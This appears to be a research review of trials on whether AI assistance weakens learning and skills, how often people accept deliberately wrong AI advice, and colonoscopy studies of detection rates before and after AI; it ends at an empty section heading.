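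Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an immediate test without it than students who had not, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, but the second is only about half a question on a ten-question test. The AI group also wrote somewhat clearer and more relevant essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

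Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a third of the first gain. The students with the lowest grades also gained very little. If that holds elsewhere, AI could widen the gap between strong and weak trainees even where it raises the average.

How students used AI appeared to matter here too. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify users from their chat logs. It classed 49% as working with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having the AI do the work. On the test a week later, the first group's advantage was 0.29 standard deviations and the second group's was 0.19. Neither figure is precise enough to rule out zero, and students had chosen how to use the tool.

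*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Saudi dental schools. Students judged from X-rays how deeply decay had spread between teeth. They then had a one-hour class with the same teacher and the same images, but for half of them the teacher showed each image both plain and with colour markings from Second Opinion, a commercial program that highlights suspected decay. The next day, 79 students took a second test without the program.

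The AI group judged 27.7 of 60 tooth surfaces correctly and the other group 27.4. Alkattan and colleagues conclude that the program did not impair independent diagnosis. The scores support that conclusion, but they can't show whether AI helps or hinders learning, because neither group measurably improved after the hour-long class. The students had already completed their radiology courses. The trial was also a poor test of lost practice, because students using the program always saw the unmarked image beside the marked one.

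### The trials side by side

| Trial | Participants | AI system | What the AI did for them | Delay before the test | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | GPT-4o | Wrote, explained or debugged code on request | Minutes | 50%, against 67% for those who never had AI |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | GPT-5 | Solved fractions or gave hints on request | None | 71% solved, against 77% |
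| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults | GPT-5 | Answered reading questions or gave hints on request | None | 76% solved, against 89% |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils | GPT-4, as a plain chatbot or a guided tutor | The chatbot gave answers; the tutor gave hints | A later exam | Lower after the chatbot, about equal after the tutor |
| Bednar and colleagues | About 100 law students | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Helped to summarise legal sources | The next tasks in the sequence | No worse from memory; better second memo, with notes |
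| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Mostly GPT-4o | Explained, summarised or drafted on request | Minutes, then about a week | 6.7 points higher, then 5.1 points higher |
| Alkattan and colleagues | 79 dental students | Second Opinion | Marked suspected decay on X-rays | One day | 27.7 of 60, against 27.4 |

Most trials did not find harm. Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments, and the average was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. But many of those experiments used tools designed for teaching. Law firms and software companies usually buy AI to get work done, so the average probably overstates what their juniors will learn.

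### Why the results disagree

Whether AI gives full answers or explanations may matter most. Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes all found better results among people who asked for explanations or hints, but the people in all three studies chose how to use AI. Randomised evidence is scarcer and points the same way. It includes the Turkish trial and *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), in which 274 people working on mathematics problems were randomly assigned hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with no help. However, access to full answers can't fully explain the differences in learning, because the Middlebury students had an unrestricted chatbot and still gained on average.

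Another possibility is that learners benefit from AI only after they have tried on their own. This would fit the experiment in which children who worked out multiplication answers learned more than children who read them from a calculator, and the developers who learned Trio by fixing their own errors. The Minnesota trial counts against it, since those students had AI from the start and did no worse. None of the trials in the table randomly varied whether people tried a problem before getting help, so the question remains open.

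The difference between learning material and practising a skill fits the results better. AI did harm when people practised a skill, such as solving fractions or finding faults in code, and then had to use it unaided. It did no harm, or helped, when people were learning new material, such as a legal rule or the basics of gene editing. AI can save people drafting time when they are learning material, without removing the reading, and the Middlebury students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching.

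The pattern has exceptions. Contractor and Reyes cite two trials, one on writing cover letters and one on modifying code, in which people who had practised with AI did better without it afterwards. In Melumad and Yun's experiment, AI users learned less material. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between types of learning task, though such comparisons often miss real differences when the studies in each group are few or varied.

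A narrower claim may hold up better, namely that AI weakens people's skill only at the parts of the work it takes over. A junior lawyer who has AI summarise cases but argues from them herself would then get worse at summarising and keep her ability to argue. Such a loss would be tolerable in many jobs, but it is more worrying when the skill is checking. AI systems now also test and correct their own work, and novices who leave this to them miss the practice that seems to have taught the developers to debug.

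Some of the trials also differ in time pressure. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues also paid a flat fee, so their participants had no financial reason to work slowly. At Middlebury, students could not leave early and earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had little reason to rush and some reason to learn. Contractor and Reyes stress that their result applies to a fixed amount of study time and could reverse if students used AI to finish sooner. They cite Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who found that AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mostly among students whose unusually fast, high-scoring homework suggested that AI had done it.

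The Minnesota students again don't fit the pattern, because those with AI finished the first memo sooner and still did well. But they knew that a partner in a fictional law firm wanted a usable memo, and they had to work from it afterwards. Most workplaces are more like the trials with time pressure than like Middlebury. An employer who gives AI to a junior employee usually expects more work from her, which may leave her no time for the explanations that seem to protect learning. To separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of the other differences, researchers would have to assign both the deadline and the kind of AI help at random.

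### Hours of practice and years of training

None of these trials shows what happens to people who train with AI for years. The longest practice, in the Turkish school, totaled six hours of sessions, while a junior who works 1,800 hours a year works 5,400 hours in three years. The longest delay before a test was about a week.

The harm could grow with time, because a developer who never understood Trio's basic ideas will find the next problem harder and have more reason to hand it to the AI. It could also fade, because she will use the library again and eventually have to fix something the AI can't. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects build up or even last until the next day. They cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui, who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with ChatGPT, but that coursework was far less than a professional training.

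Companies have also since replaced all the general-purpose models in these trials with more capable ones. Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses from coding agents, which carry out whole tasks with little human involvement, than from a chat assistant that people had to question. Newer models could also be better at teaching people who want to learn. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, but it compared only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which answer questions in a chat.

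Most of the tests also measured whether people could do the work themselves. Only the debugging questions came close to testing whether they could tell good work from bad. Studies that show people wrong AI answers test this more directly.

### A law school acts before the evidence is settled

Schools and employers have to set rules despite the mixed evidence. Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (June 2026) reported that the law school had changed its policy to protect students' skills. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, called the evidence on deskilling "complicated". He contrasted research in which AI users did worse and gave up sooner with the Minnesota trial, in which law students showed no harm from using AI.

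The Minnesota result is the more relevant of the two for a law school because it comes from law students doing legal work. But it covers only a few hours, while a law degree takes three years and a legal career perhaps forty. If a school restricts AI early in the course and this turns out to be a mistake, its students lose some convenience and perhaps some learning, whereas a school that wrongly allows AI everywhere may not find out until its graduates have to work on their own. This strengthens the case for restricting AI early in training, which the calculator studies also support, provided that students learn to use the tools before they graduate.

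Such a rule is hard to enforce. Nyarko said no school had found a way to bring the risk of cheating close to zero without measures such as logging keystrokes or tracking students' gaze. In two early pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

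## Experiments on who catches AI mistakes

Unlike most of the learning trials, experiments with seeded errors test checking directly. Researchers give people AI advice, make some of it wrong, and see who accepts the wrong advice.

Checkers can reject correct work as well as miss errors. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 contracts and gets 95 right. A junior lawyer catches four of the five bad ones but also rejects a tenth of the good ones, so only four of her 13 or 14 objections are justified. Counting only the errors she catches would overstate how well she checks, though her firm may accept the unjustified objections if a bad contract costs far more than a second look.

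### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

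When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference: inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the inexperienced rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. At every level, radiologists chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion.

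If radiologists behaved the same way with an AI system that was wrong 5% of the time, the inexperienced group would rate about 77% of all mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 80%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference, although the very experienced radiologists would be more than twice as likely to get the right answer when the AI was wrong.

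The experiment did not test participants without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so some of the errors may have come from difficult images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nobody's treatment depended on the answers. These limits make the study poor evidence of how many mistakes get through in a real clinic, though it is still decent evidence that experience helps.

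Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made the missing comparison for a different task. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) and once without it. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

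The three beginners were certain that these harmless spots were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with nine without it. The three specialists were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

The software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with it. With the software, they correctly cleared 66% of aneurysm-free patients, down from 81%, but the study was so small that this drop could be due to chance. A hospital that cares most about missed aneurysms would probably still want its beginners to have the software.

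Other measures give smaller figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. Overall accuracy improved with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned experts' earlier correct answers at a rate of 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate includes only changes from right to wrong, whereas Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating, so the two results don't conflict. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI here too.

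These studies compare people with more and less experience, but all the participants could have learned to read images before they had AI. The results support the idea that years of practice make people better at resisting wrong advice, but they can't show that a cohort trained with AI will be worse after the same number of years. Veterans also differ from beginners in confidence and seniority, which may help them disagree with a machine even when they know no more than a beginner.

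### People who could have caught the mistake

Kim's experiment helps to separate lack of knowledge from deference to the machine as causes of missed errors. When beginners read the scans without the software, they were certain about the harmless spots as often as the specialists were, so they could evidently recognise a normal vessel. They had more trouble keeping to that judgment after the software disagreed.

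Their missed aneurysms have a different cause. Without the software, beginners missed 31% of the aneurysms and specialists missed 6%. If the software had failed to mark an aneurysm, a beginner would have had no prompt to look for it and often not enough skill to find it. The same three people's errors have both causes, and more training in reading scans would help much more with this second cause than with the first.

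Skilled people can also miss an AI's mistakes because they don't look closely enough. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers in the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases without AI and later again with it. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at those cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They had caught many of the same cancers without AI six weeks earlier, so they can't have lacked the knowledge. The researchers had chosen many cases on which the AI was wrong, so the fall is weak evidence about ordinary screening.

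Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the general public with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

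In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the AI's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They were more confident in their answers than people without access (77% against 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

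The third experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those who got neither pay nor feedback. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers (7.8% against 12.4%), so they were not simply more suspicious of everything.

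A few cents and a few minutes of feedback don't teach people much mathematics, so many of those who followed wrong answers in the ordinary condition could probably have caught them. But even with pay and feedback, people left most of the wrong answers unchallenged, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting them, so ability also mattered.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
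|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Not measured | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | Not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

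The puzzle results in the table include people who had access to AI but chose not to consult it. The results also give a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be for access to it to help despite poor checking. In the first experiment, people would on average have done better with the AI than without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time. For the people with pay and feedback, who did better on their own, the threshold was about 53%. Both figures assume that people would behave the same way however often the AI erred. Most current systems would exceed both thresholds on puzzles like these. Poor checking therefore does most harm where a rare error can cause serious damage, as in medicine or payment software.

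People don't defer to AI in every setting. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Warning such people about AI errors could easily make their decisions worse.

How much people have at stake may explain some of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used online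 workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. This criticism fairly applies to Shaw and Nave's experiments, but not to Dratsch's, in which radiologists read mammograms as they do in their normal work.

### Seeing the error and following the AI anyway

In a third kind of failure, a person judges the case correctly but follows the AI's mistake anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had put the image in the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to match the AI's estimate. Trainees chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations.

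These trainees had the knowledge and used it for at least the first half of the decision. They may have thought following the machine was safer for the patient, or for themselves. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of possible legal consequences. More practice reading scans would not remove that motive, but a department could change its rules on who is responsible when someone overrules the software.

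Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. Juniors have presumably always deferred to confident seniors who were wrong, and some of what these studies call automation bias may be that older habit of deference.

Warnings alone don't seem to protect people fully. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model for six written cases. Half of the physicians received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't rule out that it helped somewhat.

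A more promising remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. The remedy has an important limit for juniors, because it requires them to produce an answer themselves. A radiologist who has rated a scan can compare her rating with the AI's, but someone who never learned to rate scans can only guess, and she has little reason to prefer her guess to the AI's rating. So even when the immediate cause of an error is that people don't look, this remedy may depend on their knowing the fundamentals.

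### When checking is easier than producing

Checking can take much less skill than doing the work. Few people could write a sorting program quickly, but anyone can run it on a list of names and see whether they come out in alphabetical order. Similarly, people who can't solve the bat-and-ball puzzle can still check an answer by adding up the two prices.

In *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, Ravindran recalls Steven Schwartz, an American lawyer with 30 years' experience who filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited six cases, all of them fake. Finding a real precedent can take hours, but a student could establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, and Schwartz had every skill needed to do so. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks such filings, had documented nearly 150 when Ravindran wrote, so lack of knowledge can't be the usual explanation for this kind of error.

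Looking up a citation in a brief shows only whether the case exists. The case may not support the argument, or the brief may leave out a better one. To notice that something is missing, a reader needs her own idea of what should be there, which comes mostly from the knowledge she would need to write the brief.

The payment code from the earlier example has the same problem, because nothing in it shows that protection against a double charge is missing. A checklist could include that protection, and good companies keep such lists, but somebody has to think of the item first. A poor design is similarly hard to catch, because each part may work and a reviewer sees the fault only if she can imagine a better arrangement.

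Ravindran thinks novices can use AI fairly safely when facts can settle the answer, though they may miss omissions, but are in a "danger zone" when the task depends on judgment. His essay is an opinion piece and doesn't test this distinction. Sánchez proposes a similar distinction for medicine, which he labels a hypothesis. He suggests that a doctor can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

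The best evidence for it so far is indirect. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. If recognising a good diagnosis were much easier than finding one, the physicians with GPT-4 should have scored closer to 92%.

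They may also have missed that advantage because they asked poor questions or ignored the answers, and the trial didn't measure why. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, offers some support by citing research that found people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. A researcher could test this by having the same people solve some problems and judge AI solutions to similar ones, then seeing how closely the two scores match for different kinds of error.

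Shaw and Nave's data contain a small hint that people can recognize a wrong answer without being able to solve the puzzle themselves. Across their studies, when people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they overruled it about 27% of the time. In roughly a quarter of those overruled cases, they gave a different wrong answer. Recognizing the error would often be enough for a junior employee, because she could take her doubt to a senior colleague. That would help much less if the senior colleague had retired and been replaced by someone who also learned mostly by approving AI output.

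Link 3 therefore seems to hold for some errors and not others. A person with modest skills can catch a fake citation or a failed calculation if she checks, but she is much less likely to catch an omission or a bad design. Being able to do the work oneself doesn't guarantee catching the AI's errors either, since very experienced radiologists still got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

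### If machines do the checking

The most serious objection to this claim is that people may not need to check AI work for much longer. On this view, the experiments above support removing the human. The physicians in Goh's study scored 16 points below the AI system they were meant to supervise, and a patient might reasonably ask why the physicians should have the final word.

Link 4 is already false for some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for eye damage without a specialist reviewing its results. It caught 87.2% of the patients with eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both results met targets set in advance with the American regulator. Clinics that use such a system don't need someone on site who can read the images, but they still depend on the trial, for which somebody had to establish which patients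 had the eye disease.

Human checkers can also fail to notice that a system is poor for reasons unrelated to their training. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors couldn't have worked out these rates from seeing one alert at a time. That took an audit of many patients, which a few people with good records could do without a skilled checker at every bedside. Part of the case for human checking may therefore be a case for auditing, which far fewer people need to know how to do.

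AI critics, a more general form of machine checking, point out faults in the output of people or other AI systems. The aneurysm software does this in a limited way, and it raised beginners to the level of specialists at finding aneurysms. Such help may not suit everyone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study of mammogram readers in which computer prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discerning and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discerning, a harm that an average over all readers would hide.

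Critics can make the same mistakes as the people they assist. The same paper tests whether medical AI agents abandon a stated position when given false findings. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models looking for software security holes rely too much on another program's reassurances. Two systems built by the same company from similar data may also miss the same errors, in which case using one to check the other adds little.

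*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of AI critics reviewing difficult work. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, along with six days to work, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for computing. The agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers. Members of the original papers' teams then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

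The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". A second run of one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

The AI reviewers did rather well at finding faults. One grader complained that the personality traits studied in the first paper appeared to be hand-picked, and the agent's own final review had made the same point. The agent's internal reviewer never recommended acceptance across many rounds of revision. But the reviews mixed fatal flaws with minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI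 reviewer.

A junior researcher with the same reviews might have done no better. An AI critic helps by finding faults for her, but she still has to recognise that one of its 20 criticisms invalidates the paper and the other 19 don't matter. AI critics could also learn to rank faults. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. This is the same problem as with the junior lawyer, and it can be tested in the same way, by giving the critics some good papers.

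The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach to a question they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. A success would weaken link 4 more than any of the medical trials do, because open-ended research is much harder to judge than a scan.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

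Mathematics has a form of machine checking that doesn't depend on a critic's judgment. An author writes a proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks whether every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, a reader doesn't need to trust the author or follow the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. Human referees would need a great deal of time to check them all line by line, but they can skip most of that work for the formally proved results.

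People still have to read the formal statement. A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, not that the statement means what the manuscript claims in English. For instance, a checker would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7. The statement is true only because no such numbers exist, so proving it reveals nothing about primes. Any mathematician would notice the problem in this example, but in research-level work the definitions can run to many lines, and a condition that excludes every interesting case may be hard to spot. People also have to decide whether a theorem is new and worth having, and to check the manuscripts without formal proofs in the usual way.

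AI systems produced both the proofs and the rejected research papers, but a program could check only the proofs against an exact standard. No program can certify in the same way that a set of experiments supports a conclusion. Most professional work is more like the experiments, because a treatment plan or a legal opinion has no formal statement to prove. Parts of it, such as a dose calculation or a filing deadline, could have one.

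Software is in between, because engineers can specify what a program should do and have a machine prove that the program does it. For the payment code, someone might specify that the program keeps retrying until the bank confirms the payment. The AI-written code could provably meet that specification and still charge customers twice. The specification would also have to say that no customer pays more than once for the same order. To include that requirement, the person writing the specification would need to know what the older engineer learned from her weekend of refunds, or use an AI system that raised the possibility of double charges and then recognise that it mattered.

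## Observations of clinicians before and after AI

Most experiments on learning and checking give people AI for a few hours. To learn how months of use affect professionals' unaided work, researchers need good existing records of results. Colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel, has such records, and researchers in Poland, Norway and Japan have used them to look for a loss of skill.

### The adenoma detection rate

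During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and can usually remove any she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one.

Patients can't tell whether a doctor overlooked a growth, so hospitals use her adenoma detection rate as a sign of how carefully she looks. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) cites population studies in which patients were less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy if their doctors had high rates. A known weakness of the rate is that a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five, so a doctor could stop looking after the first without lowering her rate. The rate also depends on the patients,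 since men and older people have more adenomas.

AI software for colonoscopy recognises suspected growths in the camera's picture and marks them on the screen. It is a different kind of system from the chatbots in most of the learning trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a summary of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without it.

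### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus program, in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the program on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from about three months before the program was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the program's introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

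The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the program was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues also express the change as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no change. Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 patients and none in 569, which gives odds of 0.40. Afterwards the odds were 0.29, or 0.73 times as high. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for which doctor examined them, the researchers put the ratio at 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

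A few doctors account for much of the fall. The rate for the five women among the 19 fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest drop, which could partly be regression to the mean, as with the law students' strongest memos. Still, the rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

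Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, showed no such fall. The doctors found 0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 afterwards. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

The later patients were three years younger on average than the earlier ones, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The statistical adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, so it could not account for a shift from, say, 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The researchers also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks differences between the two groups probably still affect the result.

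Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time.

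That is possible, but the study did not count screening examinations, so the extra patients may have filled cancelled screening appointments. The change in the mix of patients could matter more than the workload. Its effect is hard to guess, because patients with alarming symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss had a lower detection rate in this study than other patients. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors had hurried.

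The study compares autumn with winter and includes no centre that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected purely at random. The program came on automatically on certain dates, but staff who knew the schedule could have booked some patients for particular days.

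On days when the program was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below their rate of 28.4% before they had it. If AI had raised detection as much as in the randomised trials, and the doctors had become careless only on days without it, the rate on AI days should have been above 28.4%. Something may therefore have lowered detection on both kinds of day, such as a change in patients or a loss of attention that the program only partly made up for. The program may also have helped less than in the trials. At Stanford, where Zhou works, doctors using a similar program for three months found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations, compared with 41.8% without it, and their unit did not keep it.

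Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They did 648 unaided examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so they still had plenty of practice. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a mark on the screen might recover quickly once she knows that none will appear, but one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining.

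van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study with the same main title, give a more favourable interpretation. They suggest that doctors with reliable AI spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The steady number of advanced adenomas fits this idea, but the study did not measure how the doctors divided their attention.

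In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. That description is fair, because the study gives good reason to look for an effect of AI on unaided work but only weak evidence of its size or cause.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with a program called GI Genius, then without it again. Six were experienced (more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies) and seven were inexperienced (between 100 and 1,000). They did 5,013 examinations in all. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

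The Norwegian researchers used a different measure, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) measuring 5 millimetres or more. Doctors judged the size by eye against an instrument of known size, so nobody had to wait for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

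AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84) but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. The odds ratio for the final phase compared with the first was 1.03 for the inexperienced doctors (0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using AI neither taught the doctors anything lasting nor reduced their skill.

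The inexperienced doctors' rate rose to 36.3% in the final phase mostly because three of the seven, all with below-average rates to begin with, did few of the examinations. They did only 14, 17 and 25 in that phase, although the plan was at least 100 each. If every inexperienced doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's final figure would still have been 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 allows for these differences between doctors.

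However, it does not allow for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' final patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with a much lower polyp rate in this study. Both changes make finding polyps more likely, so the steady result could hide a small loss of skill. The mix of patients may have had the opposite effect for the experienced doctors, because fewer of their final patients were having check-ups after an earlier polyp or cancer.

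The trial also had no parallel group of doctors who never used AI, which would be needed to tell whether AI held the inexperienced doctors back. Their final examinations came, on average, 17 months after their first ones in the study. Beginners would normally improve over that time, so ending where they started could mean that AI hindered their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little left to gain.

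### How far the two studies disagree

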